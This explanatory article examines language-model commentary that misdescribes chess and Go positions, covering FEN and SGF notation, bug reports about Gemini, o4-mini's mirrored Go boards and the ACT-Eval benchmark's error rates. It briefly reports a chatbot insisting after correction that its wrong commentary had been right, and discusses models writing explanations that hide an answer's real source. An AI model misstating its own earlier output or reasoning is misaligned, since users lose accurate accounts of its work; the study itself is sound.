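# Language-model commentary that misreads chess and Go positions

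## How a position is written down and what commentary claims about it

Chess and Go players learn much of what they know from commentary, the written notes that explain what a move does, what it threatens and who stands better. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write such notes on request, fluently and with the right vocabulary, but the notes often don't match the board. A model may mention a bishop that was captured ten moves earlier, describe a white stone as Black's, or recommend an illegal move. Hallucinated grounding is commentary that claims to describe a given position but makes false statements about it. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, got 22.0% of its checkable statements about chess positions wrong when it worked without tools.

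Board games are good for studying the problem because a computer can check much of what a commentator writes. Checking starts from a written record of the position, and the format of these records explains how some mistakes can arise.

### Chess squares, FEN and the ASCII board

A chessboard has eight columns, called files, lettered a to h from White's left, and eight rows, called ranks, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. A square's name combines its file and rank, so e4 is on the fifth file and the fourth rank. A move is written as a capital letter for the piece followed by the square it moves to, so Nf3 means a knight moves to f3. The knight is N because K stands for king. A pawn move is written as the square alone.

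Language models usually receive a position as text, most often in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, which fits a whole position on one line. According to the *PGN-Standard*, the document that defines it, David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, designed the original in the 19th century and Steven Edwards later extended it for chess software. One of the standard's own examples is the position after White has played e4, Black has answered c5 and White has played Nf3:

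```
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

Spaces divide the line into six fields. The longest field places the pieces, rank by rank from the eighth down to the first, with a slash between ranks and each rank running from file a to file h. Capitals stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's: p for pawn, r for rook, n for knight, b for bishop, q for queen, k for king. A digit counts empty squares in a row. Decoded, the example reads:

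- Rank 8, `rnbqkbnr`: Black's rook, knight, bishop, queen, king, bishop, knight and rook, all at home.
- Rank 7, `pp1ppppp`: black pawns on a7 and b7, nothing on c7, then pawns from d7 to h7.
- Rank 6, `8`: eight empty squares.
- Rank 5, `2p5`: two empty squares, a black pawn on c5, five empty squares.
- Rank 4, `4P3`: a white pawn on e4.
- Rank 3, `5N2`: a white knight on f3.
- Rank 2, `PPPP1PPP`: white pawns everywhere except e2.
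- Rank 1, `RNBQKB1R`: White's pieces at home, with a gap on g1 where the knight stood.

The short fields at the end record what the placement of the pieces doesn't show. The `b` means that Black is to move. `KQkq` means that both players still have the right to castle (move king and rook in one turn) on either side of the board. The dash means that the last move was not a two-square pawn advance, which could have allowed a capture called en passant. The 1 counts the moves by either player since the last pawn move or capture, for a rule that allows a draw after too many such moves, and the 2 is the move number. The placement and these fields together make up the board state.

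The castling field can be misread because it records a right to castle in the future. According to the standard, pieces in the way may prevent castling at the moment. In the example, Black has the right to castle on either side but can't currently do so because pieces stand between the king and both rooks.

The same position as an ASCII board, a grid with one character per square, looks like this:

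```
r n b q k b n r
p p . p p p p p
. . . . . . . .
. . p . . . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B . R
```

*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) treats FEN and the grid as equivalent in meaning and exactly convertible, though models can read one far better than the other. The bare grid shows only where the pieces are, so the side to move and the castling rights have to be given separately. The FEN line does not contain the string "f3". To find the knight, a reader has to count five empty squares to reach the f-file, see that `5N2` is the sixth group, and remember that the groups start from the top, which makes it rank 9 − 6 = 3. A reader who counts from the wrong end puts the knight on f6, which is also a plausible square for a knight.

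### Two ways of numbering a Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid that normally measures 19 by 19. A group of stones with no empty point beside it comes off the board. *Specification of the Go Text Protocol, version 2, draft 1* (Farnebäck, 2002) sets out the coordinates that Go programs use to communicate with one another. Letters label the columns from left to right, A to T without I, and numbers label the rows from 1 at the bottom to 19 at the top, so A1 is the lower left corner and T19 the upper right. In a later draft, Farnebäck (2002) noted that the online server IGS and many others number the board the same way.

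Game records follow another convention, the Smart Game Format (SGF), which writes a point as two lowercase letters. In *SGF FF[4]*, the format's specification for Go, the first letter gives the column from the left and the second gives the row from the top. SGF uses the letter i, which the protocol skips, so the column letters match from A to H and are off by one after that. SGF's i is the protocol's J, and its s is the protocol's T.

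The row mismatch follows a simple formula. A point on row r, counted from the bottom of a 19×19 board, has 19 − r rows above it. Counted from the top it lies on row (19 − r) + 1, which is 20 − r. Anyone who takes a number from one system and reads it in the other moves the stone from row r to row 20 − r, a mirror image across the middle of the board. Row 10 alone stays put. (On a board of N rows the formula becomes N + 1 − r.)

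D4, near the lower left corner, is written `dp` in SGF, meaning the fourth column and the sixteenth row from the top. A careless reader may take this for D16, near the upper left. Q16 is `pd` in SGF, and reading that as P4 gets both the row and the column wrong.

Reading the rows upside down is not an obvious error, because the mirror image of a sensible Go position is also a sensible Go position. Farnebäck's specification lists the points where a weaker player's handicap stones go, and the nine-stone pattern looks the same when flipped top to bottom: D4 swaps with D16, Q4 with Q16, and K4 with K16, while the three stones on row 10 stay in place. A program that read every row upside down would still describe that opening setup correctly, and the error would show only once play had made the top of the board differ from the bottom.

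KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, uses both row orders in a single reply. It names moves in the protocol's style, such as C4, but gives its forecast of who will own each point as a list of numbers from A19, in the top left corner, to T1. Software that passes the forecast to a language model has to convert one order to the other.

Unlike FEN, which records a single position, an SGF file usually stores the moves of a game. A program has to replay them and remove captured stones to determine which stones are on the board. KataGo's documentation recommends supplying the real moves where possible, because they let the program apply the ko rules, which forbid certain repetitions of an earlier position.

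### Rules libraries and engines

Software that answers questions about a position comes in two main forms. One is a rules library, which encodes how the pieces move but not what makes a move good. It can report what is on a square, list the legal moves, find every piece that attacks a given square, and show the position that results from a sequence of moves. These answers follow from the rules, so any two correct libraries give the same answers.

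Chess engines such as Stockfish and Go engines such as KataGo look for strong moves by searching possible continuations, judging the positions they reach and ranking the candidate moves. The Python chess library python-chess runs the engine as a separate program, and its *Source code for chess.engine* defines an error for an engine process that exits unexpectedly. Both the library and the engine can serve as verifiers. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) uses that word for any external procedure that computes a label, a number or a yes-or-no judgement for a model's claim.

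An engine's most familiar output is its evaluation. Chess engines count in centipawns, where 100 is roughly the value of one pawn. The same number of centipawns can matter a great deal or hardly at all, so Hebbar and colleagues convert an evaluation c, from the viewpoint of the player to move, into an estimated chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+\exp(-0.00368208\,c)} - 1\right)$$

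A level position has a win percentage of 50%. Going from level to 100 centipawns behind lowers it by about nine percentage points, while going from 1,000 centipawns ahead to 900 ahead lowers it by about one. Lichess labels a move by how many points it loses. A move that loses more than 10 is an inaccuracy, more than 20 a mistake and more than 30 a blunder. Whether a move is a blunder can therefore be computed, though the cut-offs are a convention. Hebbar and colleagues left out inaccuracies when they scored verdicts on moves because human annotators often disagree with the engine about them.

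Engines also return a principal variation, the sequence of best moves they predict for both sides. KataGo's documentation includes a sample reply for a position from a handicap game with two extra black stones, after one further move by each side. KataGo ranks Q5 first, where 495 of its 500 search visits went, and gives a win rate of 0.867, a lead of about 8.2 points and a principal variation of eleven moves that begins Q5, R5, Q6. The reply doesn't state which player the win rate and lead refer to. A setting in a separate configuration file determines that, and a writer who overlooks it can report that the wrong side is winning. Chess software had the same problem three decades ago. The *PGN-Standard* specifies that scores in a related format should be given from the viewpoint of the player to move, and criticizes HIARCS, a program of the time, for apparently doing otherwise.

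An evaluation is also an estimate that a deeper search can change, so careful researchers state their settings. Hebbar and colleagues ran Stockfish 14.1 to a depth of 18, and Ananthula and Kumarappan gave KataGo 2,000 visits per position. Engines play so much better than people that their evaluations are a reasonable standard for practical purposes, but an evaluation is weaker evidence than the result of using a library to look up what is on f3.

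### One sentence, six claims

Commentary packs several kinds of claim into a single sentence. Here is an invented one about the chess position above:

*White's knight on f3 attacks the pawn on c5, and although Black can castle at once, White is already winning because the white pieces work together better.*

| Claim | Type | What can decide it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white knight stands on f3 | Placement | Rules library | True |
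| A black pawn stands on c5 | Placement | Rules library | True |
| The knight attacks that pawn | Tactics | Rules library | False; a knight on f3 does not reach c5 |
| Black can castle now | Legality | Rules library | False; other pieces are in the way |
| White is already winning | Evaluation | Engine | False; engines score this opening as close to level |
| White's pieces work together better | Strategy | No program, as worded | Open |

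Half of the claims are false, yet the sentence reads just as well. The word "because" adds a seventh claim, that White's supposed win comes from the pieces working together. Hebbar and colleagues' checker examines such links along with the facts they join. They call a self-contained factual statement from a commentary an atomic claim and split it further where needed. In their example, a commentator writes that a queen move to e4 centralizes the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an advance down the e-file. The queen does reach e4, but it does not attack b4 from there, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Only one of the three parts is true, so the whole atomic claim counts as wrong.

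A library can determine from the geometry of the board whether a piece attacks a square, but an engine has to search the opponent's best replies to find out whether the attack wins anything. Many tactical claims also concern positions that have not arisen yet, such as what White could capture after two more moves, so a checker has to play those moves first and test the claim on the resulting position.

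The accuracy of strategic commentary depends heavily on how strictly the checker reads its words. Hebbar and colleagues exclude purely strategic claims, such as those about initiative or coordination, from their measure of accuracy because no tool result could contradict them. They also accept that a move "threatens" another whenever the follow-up is legal, even if it would gain nothing, which a strict chess teacher would object to. Ananthula and Kumarappan instead gave some strategic vocabulary in Go a numerical definition. They divided the board into five regions and labelled which colour controls each by applying a threshold of 0.5 to KataGo's ownership forecast. A program can then check a claim about who controls the left side, provided the commentator used "control" in the same sense.

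Hallucinated grounding covers false claims about placement, legality, tactics and evaluation. The plainest cases are false statements about the static position, such as naming the wrong piece, square or colour, which Hebbar and colleagues class as board comprehension errors. Vague advice that would suit any game may be useless, but it is not hallucinated grounding because it contains no false claim about the board.

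### Truth about the board and faithfulness to the model

Commentary can also mislead readers about the model that wrote it. A model might recommend Nf3 because the move is frequent in its training text, then explain that the knight attacks e5. This explanation is true of the board but does not describe how the model reached its answer. Conversely, if a model chooses a move because it misread a bishop's position, an exact report of its reasoning is faithful to the model but false about the board.

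Ananthula and Kumarappan describe the general problem that a model can give an answer and then write a plausible explanation that leaves out the answer's real source. A rules library can catch the misplaced bishop, but it cannot detect that Nf3 came from habit, because the position does not show how the model chose the move. Detecting that requires evidence about the model itself, such as results from experiments that alter its internal activity and test whether the answer changes.

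Researchers do not always distinguish in their wording between text that misrepresents the model's reasoning and text that misdescribes the input. Ananthula and Kumarappan define faithfulness in terms of the model's internal reasoning, but they also call a text "unfaithful" when it describes the wrong input, as when their model explained code for a simple cipher as a search for palindromes. This second failure closely resembles commentary that puts a knight on the wrong square, and a reader can confirm it by comparing the text with the input, without examining the model's internals.

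## Documented cases, checked against the board

Forum users and researchers have published wrong commentaries together with the positions they describe, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The chess cases are easier to judge because a FEN line gives the location of every piece. In Go, the published positions are sometimes doubtful, so some apparent model errors may come from how people recorded the board.

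### Three bug reports about Gemini

Three bug reports on Google's forum for Gemini developers concern chess commentary. The people who posted them asked Gemini to help write them, so the reports' descriptions of the board need checking as much as the commentary does.

The simplest is *Halluciation* (the spelling is the poster's), which concerns this endgame:

```
k7/5p2/4p1p1/4P3/5PKP/5R1P/8/5r2 b - - 9 48
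```

Black moved the rook from f1 to g1, giving check. Gemini criticized the move for missing a chance to attack "the vulnerable h1 pawn" and recommended Rd1 instead. But h1 was empty. Before the move, rank 1 was `5r2`, which means its only piece was the black rook on f1. A pawn can never stand on h1, because white pawns start on rank 2 and only move up the board, and a black pawn that reaches rank 1 must promote. White's pawns on the h-file were on h3 and h4.

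Hebbar and colleagues call this error "wrong-piece-at-square", a label that also covers a piece placed on an empty square. The rest of the advice here depends on the error, since Gemini's commentary mentions the pawn three times and gives it as the reason for preferring Rd1. That reasoning would fail even if the pawn existed, because a rook on f1 already attacks h1 along the empty rank and would still attack it from g1. Gemini's statements that Rg1+ is check and that White can block with Rg3 are correct, so a reader who checked only those would find no error.

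In *D5 is a light square on a chessboard*, the mistake is smaller. The commentary came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the position was:

```
2kB3r/ppp2qp1/1bp5/3b1p1p/4N3/3P3P/PP2QPP1/R3R1K1 b - - 0 18
```

After Black's king captured the bishop on d8 (18...Kxd8), Gemini suggested that White could answer Nc3, attacking Black's "dark-squared Bishop on d5". The bishop on d5 is light-squared, which matters to chess players because a bishop can never leave its colour. A square is dark if its file number (counting a to h as 1 to 8) plus its rank is even, and light if the sum is odd. For d5 the sum is 4 + 5 = 9. Black's dark-squared bishop is on b6, where the sum is 8. Gemini was right that Black has a bishop on d5 and that a knight on c3 would attack it.

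The report overlooks a worse description in the same passage. Gemini wrote that 18...Kxd8 "immediately retreats" and called the move passive, but the king captures a bishop by moving along its own back rank from c8 to d8. The zero near the end of the FEN means that White's last move was a capture or a pawn move, so Black was probably recapturing. Gemini also praised Nc3 for "developing a piece", which normally means bringing one into play, although the knight would be moving backwards from the centre.

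The user then asked about the bishop in a chat in Google's AI Mode. The chatbot replied that a bishop on d5 is dark-squared. It stated that the colours alternate, then listed both d4 and d5 as dark. When the user objected, the chatbot corrected its list and gave the right rule for finding a square's colour by adding file and rank. It then said the original commentary had been correct all along, though that commentary had called the bishop dark-squared. The original mistake occurred even though, according to the report, the instructions for the commentary already contained a "critical grounding rule" and a verification step.

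The complaint in *LLM Chess Logic Hallucination* is harder to check, because the position and the moves don't quite join up:

```
4r2k/p1p4p/1p1n4/4pr2/PP4q1/2Q2pP1/2PN1P1P/4RR1K w - - 4 24
```

The engine line in the report runs 24...Qh3 25. Nxf3 Qxf1+ 26. Ng1. Gemini described the capture on f1 as "forcing an exchange of queens". According to the report, this is wrong because Black's queen takes a rook there while White's queen remains on c3. But the FEN has White to move and the line begins with Black's move, so White's 24th move is missing and c3 is the queen's square in a position one move too early.

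The missing move does not matter, because White's queen could not have been the piece on f1. A queen on c3 can't reach f1 in one move, and White's own rook was already there. If the other rook had still been on e1, it could have taken the black queen on f1, but in the engine's line White only blocks the check with the knight. White's missing move must therefore have been with the rook on e1, which leaves the queen on c3, as reported.

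Even so, this is the mildest of the three errors. The queens are traded two moves later in the same line, with 27...Qc4 28. Qxc4 Nxc4, so a generous reader could take Gemini's phrase as a summary of where the line leads. But a learner following the moves would look for a queen on f1 and miss that Black has won a rook. Gemini's explanation of its error contains another mistake, describing White's knight as going to f3 "to defend g2". The knight stops the checkmate on g2 by capturing the pawn that supported Black's queen, since a knight on f3 does not guard g2.

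### A bishop one square off

Pedro and Werewolf (2025), in *Gemini*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, described how several chatbots handled chess. Pedro's test was a puzzle in which White has to force checkmate in two moves:

```
1K1R3N/Bp1pp2p/1r2P2p/1p1rkp2/3R1N2/8/B2P2Q1/8 w - - 0 1
```

Another member, Chet Day, posted the answer he got from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. Claude began by listing nine pieces with their squares and got eight right. It put a white bishop on b7, but rank 7 of the FEN starts with `Bp`, which means the bishop is on a7 and a black pawn is on b7.

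Claude's solution began with the queen going to g5 "with check". The queen can reach g5, but it does not give check there because a black pawn on f5 stands between it and the king on e5. Claude had placed that pawn correctly and, a few lines later, gave it as the reason the king could not escape to f5, so a correct list of pieces would not have made the answer correct. The solution also overlooked the pawn on h6, which could take the queen.

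Individual failures go out of date quickly. Pedro had tried the puzzle on five chatbots when he posted it in February 2025, and only ChatGPT had found even the first move, Nh5. By late July, Werewolf reported that OpenAI's o3 Pro had solved it in about ten minutes and backed its answer with analysis.

### Three Go commentaries by o4-mini

Ananthula and Kumarappan printed three Go commentaries by o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, as examples of fluent writing that does not match the board. The commentaries came from a trial run for a training experiment, in which the model gave 1,373 responses to 70 positions. The positions came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a site where volunteers review games by weaker players.

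o4-mini described a middle-game position with 69 stones as having a black wall across columns H to L, a cutting point near N10 where White might invade, and a possible white link at L4. Ananthula and Kumarappan judge the coordinates inaccurate, but they do not list the stones' positions, so readers cannot check this judgment.

The smallest position is more useful. It has four stones, White's at H4, P4 and P16 and Black's at D15. The commentary names three: black stones at H16 and P15, and a "lone" white stone at D5. Measured against the published list, all three colours and all three rows are wrong, and Ananthula and Kumarappan treat the coordinates as hallucinated. The columns are all right, though, and the wrong rows have a pattern. The formula for rows counted from the wrong end, 20 − r, gives this result:

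| o4-mini's stone | Row mirrored | Colour swapped as well | Published stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black H16 | 20 − 16 = 4 | White H4 | White H4 |
| White D5 | 20 − 5 = 15 | Black D15 | Black D15 |
| Black P15 | 20 − 15 = 5 | White P5 | White P4, one row away |

If the board is mirrored top to bottom, two stones match exactly and P15 is one row off. The word "lone" fits too, since the published position has a single black stone facing several white ones, the reverse of what o4-mini described. Ananthula and Kumarappan do not propose a mirror image; it is an inference from the coordinates they published, and four stones are weak evidence. P15 doesn't help, because it is one row from P16 without the mirror and one row from P4 with it. D5 could also be D15 with a digit missing, so only H16 requires the mirror to explain it. Opening stones usually stand on the third, fourth or fifth line from an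 edge, so someone guessing among rows 3, 4, 5, 15, 16 and 17 would hit two given rows about once in 36 tries.

The remaining commentary is about a corner fight with 16 stones. Ananthula and Kumarappan place white stones around D4 to F4 and black stones from E3 to H3, near the bottom of the board. o4-mini's commentary puts the fight at the top, with a black four-stone group at D16–E17 cutting a white chain of D17, E17 and F17, and more black stones at C17 and G16. Mirroring the rows moves the fight to the correct corner.

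| o4-mini's stone | Mirrored point | Published stone there |
|---|---|---|
| Black D16 | D4 | White |
| White F17 | F3 | Black |
| E17, given to both colours | E3 | Black |
| White D17 | D3 | None listed |
| Black C17 | C3 | None listed |
| Black G16 | G4 | None listed, but beside White's row |

The colours are again reversed at D4 and F3. The fit is looser here, partly because the published description covers only about seven of the 16 stones. Without mirroring, none of o4-mini's points matches a stone in that description.

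### Who turned the board over?

o4-mini may have misread a correct board, or the prompt may have shown it an inverted one. The model may also have had the rows right, and the published list may have them wrong. The same paper contains evidence for this last explanation in examples from a different model, where Ananthula and Kumarappan print Go positions next to comments by the human reviewers, who were looking at the actual games.

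One of these positions lists black stones at E17 and C13, and white stones at D17, F17 and F16. The reviewer discusses E3 and C7 and mentions white stones "on the bottom", but the listed position has no stones near either point. Mirroring the rows moves E17 to E3 and C13 to C7, and puts the three white stones around E3 at the bottom. In another example, the list has White's corner stones at D17 and C16, in the upper left, but the reviewer puts White's territory in the lower left. Mirroring the rows makes both reviews fit the listed stones, without swapping the colours.

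At least some of the published lists therefore seem to be upside down. Go Teaching Ladder reviews are SGF files, and a program that copied their row numbers without converting them would produce this flip. If the same thing happened to the four-stone position, the real stones stood at H16 and D5, where o4-mini put them. The other model repeated back a fragment of a prompt with the row numbers 19, 18, 17 in that order, which is consistent with a board printed the usual way up. The Go position in the paper's main text can't show whether the lists were flipped, because its black stones at Q15, Q10 and Q5 and white stones at D17 and D3 look the same after a flip.

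Researchers sometimes give a model a reflected board on purpose. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, a 2026 paper, the instructions for the model that grades explanations warn that the chess-playing model may see the board reflected, from the viewpoint of the side to move. Without that warning, a grader could mistake a correct description in reflected coordinates for a hallucination.

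The listed colours agree with the human reviews, so o4-mini either confused Black with White or misunderstood the symbols in its prompt. The mirror does not explain this error. Ananthula and Kumarappan describe o4-mini's task but don't print the prompt, so the symbols remain unknown. Two smaller errors remain in either orientation. The P stone is one row off, and E17 can't belong to both a black group and a white chain.

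Ananthula and Kumarappan label the four-stone position move 51, which is also odd. After 51 alternating moves from an empty board, the players would have placed 26 black stones and 25 white ones, so 47 would have to have been captured to leave three white stones and one black. In their other two positions, the number of stones equals the move number. SGF files can also hold side variations and positions set up by hand, so this position may come from one of those, or the program may have lost stones while replaying the game. Because o4-mini also described a nearly empty board, its input probably showed the same few stones. The Go Teaching Ladder publishes its reviews by default, and replaying the original file could explain the missing stones and settle the board's orientation.

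Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude from the three commentaries that o4-mini is limited more by how it reads the board than by its knowledge of the vocabulary. The contradiction at E17 supports this conclusion, and so do the colour errors if the prompt was clear. The wrong rows are weak evidence until someone establishes the board's orientation in the model's input. A mismatch in orientation would also have lowered the model's scores in the trial, which depended on matching KataGo's moves.

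When Ananthula and Kumarappan gave SmolLM-3B, a small open model, an empty Go board, it wrote repeatedly that the position "is a ko". In a ko, the players could keep recapturing single stones, so one can't arise on an empty board. Across 100 positions, they found no real analysis in any of SmolLM-3B's replies, whereas o4-mini's mistakes appear in paragraphs that a Go teacher might have written.

### Positions given as pictures

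Many people show a chatbot a screenshot instead of typing out the position, so it also has to recognize the pieces. ZME Science covered a match of about 90 minutes in which a user named Caruso sent ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, screenshots of its game against Atari's old *Video Chess*. ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops and at times lost track of the whole board. The account gives readers much less to check than a quoted comment with the position in FEN would.

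A 2026-era example comes from *ChatGPT can help scoring*, a thread on the forum of the Online Go Server. It opens with a player who was pleased that ChatGPT had counted a nearly finished game accurately from a screenshot. Another member then posted answers from two models to a scoring request. Under the Japanese rules used there, players count the empty points they surround (territory) and the stones they have captured, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before counting, they also have to agree which stones still on the board are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture. The answers look like this:

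| Source | Dead white stones | Dead black stones | Black territory | White territory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 16 | White by 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 3 | 4 | 38 | White by 44.5 |
| A forum member | 7 | 1 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Each model added its own figures correctly. Gemini listed the points one by one, and they do add up to 38 for White. But the two results are 41 points apart for the same game, so a reader can tell without seeing the picture that at least one is wrong. The forum member's count of dead stones contradicts both models. If that count is right, both models misread the game.

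The disagreement does not show what went wrong. A model could identify every stone correctly and still misjudge which ones are dead, and judging one large group differently can change the score by dozens of points. However, Gemini's description of J17, J18, J19 and K19 as being in the "top left area" is wrong in any position, because K is the middle column of a 19×19 board and J is next to it.

### How these cases came to light

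Users posted bug reports when they noticed a mistake and had no reason to post correct analyses. None of the reports gives the number of analyses the user had read. Ananthula and Kumarappan had 1,373 responses and printed three, chosen to illustrate typical failures. Such examples can't be used to calculate a meaningful error rate. The models are also dated, and even the newest ones here, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have successors.

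Gemini also helped write the reports' explanations of the errors. These attribute the d5 mistake to a failure to compute the pattern of light and dark squares, and the queen exchange to confusion over the word "forcing". Both are plausible guesses made after the event, and nobody tested either, for instance by changing the prompt to see whether the error went away. In the h1 case, a forum reply asked for the model's name, a way to reproduce the error and results from other models, but nobody answered in the thread.

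## Audits that check each claim on the board

To estimate how often models misread boards, an auditor has to choose the positions in advance and check every claim in the commentary, including those that seem correct. The most detailed such audit is ACT-Eval, which Hebbar and colleagues published in August 2026 with a set of chess positions and results for six models. Another language model does part of the checking, so the accuracy of the error rates depends on the accuracy of its verdicts.

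### From a paragraph to single facts

ACT-Eval uses GPT-5.4 to break a commentary on one chess move into atomic claims, each of which has to make sense on its own. In one example from the instructions, a commentator writes that a knight capture on d7 removes a defender, and that White can take a bishop on g6 "after the expected Nh5". The second claim is true only if the capture on d7 came first, so GPT-5.4 has to write out the whole sequence, Nxd7 Nh5, before the claim about g6. It lists claims about alternatives to the move played separately, because they concern a different position. It also leaves out history, biography and general chess wisdom, and records whether the commentary as a whole calls the move good, bad or neither.

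GPT-5.4 then splits the atomic claims into sub-claims, each a single fact that a program might confirm or refute. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, labels them by type, such as threat, piece placement or sequence of moves. The labels determine which extra guidance the judge receives.

The judge is GPT-5.4 once more, now with more than 15 chess tools. It has to call at least one of them before it gives a verdict. The tools fall into five groups:

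| Group | Questions the tools can answer |
|---|---|
| Position | What stands on e4? Which moves are legal? |
| Attack and defence | Which squares does this piece attack? Is it pinned? |
| Geometry | Are these two squares on one diagonal? Is the e-file open? |
| Variations | What does the board look like after these moves? |
| Engine | How much worse is this move than the best one? |

The judge also has to check each claim against the right position. A claim that a bishop now pins a knight has to be checked against the position after the move, and a claim about where the knight used to stand against the position before it. Even a perfectly accurate tool can mark a true claim false if the judge gives it the wrong FEN.

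Under the instructions, the judge should be strict about pieces, colours, squares and legality, but lenient about idiom. For example, a reply can count as "forced" even when other moves are legal, as long as every alternative is at least as bad. The judge may call a sub-claim false only when a tool result contradicts it.

### The queen on e4

The earlier example of the queen move to e4 illustrates how the tools and the judge divide the work.

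| Sub-claim | What the tools returned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qe4 centralizes the queen | The queen moved from b1 to e4 | True |
| The queen attacks the bishop on b4 | The squares attacked from e4 do not include b4 | False |
| The queen prepares to infiltrate along the e-file | A pawn on e5 blocks the file | False |

The false claim that the queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4 is an understandable mistake. Both squares are on the same rank, so the queen would attack the bishop if c4 and d4 were empty. Since it doesn't, one of those squares must be occupied. A commentator who knew how queens move but had lost track of one piece could have made the same claim.

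The verdict on the e-file required more interpretation. The tool only listed the attacked squares, and no rules library has a function for "infiltrate", so the judge had to decide that the word meant moving up the file and that a pawn on the next square ruled this out.

### Three measures of a commentary

Hebbar and colleagues report two accuracy figures. The sub-claim error rate is the share of checkable sub-claims that fail, and factual precision is the share of atomic claims in which everything holds. The queen claim counts as two failures out of three for the error rate and one failure out of one for precision. Precision therefore falls quickly as claims get longer. If each of three sub-claims has a 22% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all three are right only 0.78³ ≈ 47% of the time.

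A commentary can be accurate and still miss the point of a move, which is why ACT-Eval also compares it with gold atoms, the ideas an expert annotator considered worth mentioning. One of the examples is this position, in which Black plays Qh4+:

```
8/pn2Q3/1p1p2pk/2pP2rp/P1P2q2/1NP5/6B1/2R4K b - - 15 47
```

The two reference claims are that White's king has to go to g1 and that Black can then win the queen with Rxg2+. The black rook on g5 blocks the diagonal between Black's queen on h4 and White's queen on e7. Capturing on g2 gives check and opens that diagonal, so Black takes the queen after White deals with the check.

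One commentary explained all this and scored two out of two. Another praised the move and correctly observed that blocking with Bh3 would allow Qxh3 mate, but it never mentioned the rook capture, so it scored zero. Bh3 is legal, so the king is "forced" to g1 only in the idiomatic sense that the judge's instructions allow. Hebbar and colleagues use the term "atomic recall" for the share of gold atoms found in a commentary. A commentator who explains a different but equally sound idea gets no credit for it.

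The remaining measure concerns the verdict on the move itself. Of the 265 clearly good or clearly bad moves, 224 were sound, so a commentator who never criticized anything would be right 84.5% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Hebbar and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of criticized moves that really were bad with the share of bad moves that the commentary criticized:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

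Here P is the first share and R the second. A commentator with no criticisms scores zero.

### Error rates without tools

The benchmark has 325 pairs of a position and a move. Seventy-five come from six games in Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess: Move by Move*, and 50 from an annotated Lichess study of the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. These 125 have gold atoms. For the other 200, Hebbar and colleagues used Maia2, a program that predicts human moves, to find positions where a good club player has more than a 10% chance of making a mistake. They paired each position once with the engine's best move and once with the predicted human mistake. Because more than half of the pairs use positions chosen for their difficulty, the benchmark's error rates may not hold for an ordinary game.

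Each model received only the FEN and the move, with instructions to explain the move to an intermediate player. The results without tools were:

| Model | Sub-claim error rate (95% interval) | Factual precision | Atomic recall | F1 for bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% (8.7–13.0) | 74.3% | 58.2% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% (18.8–22.8) | 55.3% | 45.3% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% (19.9–24.1) | 53.9% | 44.6% | 12.5 |
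| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% (33.3–40.1) | 40.5% | 30.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% (40.7–47.4) | 24.7% | 16.0% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% (52.2–58.7) | 22.0% | 13.9% | 27.6 |

Gemini made about half as many errors as Claude and GPT-5.4, whose intervals overlap too much to rank the two. Roughly a quarter of Gemini's atomic claims were still at least partly false. Tools lowered the error rate of every model that had them, to between 7.5% and 14.4%.

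Kim and colleagues, a team that shares several members with the ACT-Eval group, later used a similar tool-using judge to test Qwen3-8B. Before any further training, the model's error rate was 61.5% when it read positions as FEN and 56.6% when it read them as an ASCII board, which is close to the earlier figure. The share of correct claims was also slightly lower with the ASCII board, at 17.1% against 20.1% with FEN, so neither format was better on both measures.

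Oddly, the weakest commentators scored best at spotting bad moves. GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves and Claude 40, close to the true number of 41 bad moves. But the published percentages imply that only five of GPT-5.4's criticisms and nine of Claude's were correct. Picking 39 of the 265 moves at random would catch about six bad ones on average (39 × 41 / 265), so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. Qwen3-32B caught 27 bad moves, compared with the 14 expected by chance, but it also wrongly criticized 64 others.

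Gemini caught 20.0% of the bad moves and DeepSeek caught 71.4%. Neither percentage is possible with a total of 41 bad moves, but 4 out of 20 would give the first and 15 out of 21 the second. Hebbar and colleagues probably scored these two models on fewer than 325 pairs. A smaller set is unlikely to explain Gemini's lead, because GPT-5.4's error rate with tools was almost the same on the full set (9.2%) as on a subset of 225 pairs (9.5%) that they used for another experiment.

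### Misplaced pieces and long lines

The judge also assigns each error to a category, and Hebbar and colleagues group the categories into five classes:

- **Board comprehension:** a false statement about the static position, which includes calling a blocked file open.
- **Legality:** a move or sequence that the rules don't allow, often because the commentator lost track of an earlier move.
- **Tactical reasoning:** a threat that doesn't exist, or a "forced" reply when good alternatives are available.
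- **Quality evaluation:** praise or criticism that the engine contradicts.
- **Other:** everything else.

The open-weight models mostly make board comprehension and legality errors, such as putting pieces on the wrong squares, naming the wrong attackers and proposing illegal continuations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly describe the current position correctly, but they tend to make errors when they write out several moves in a row. The continuation starts sensibly, then stops matching the board a few moves later.

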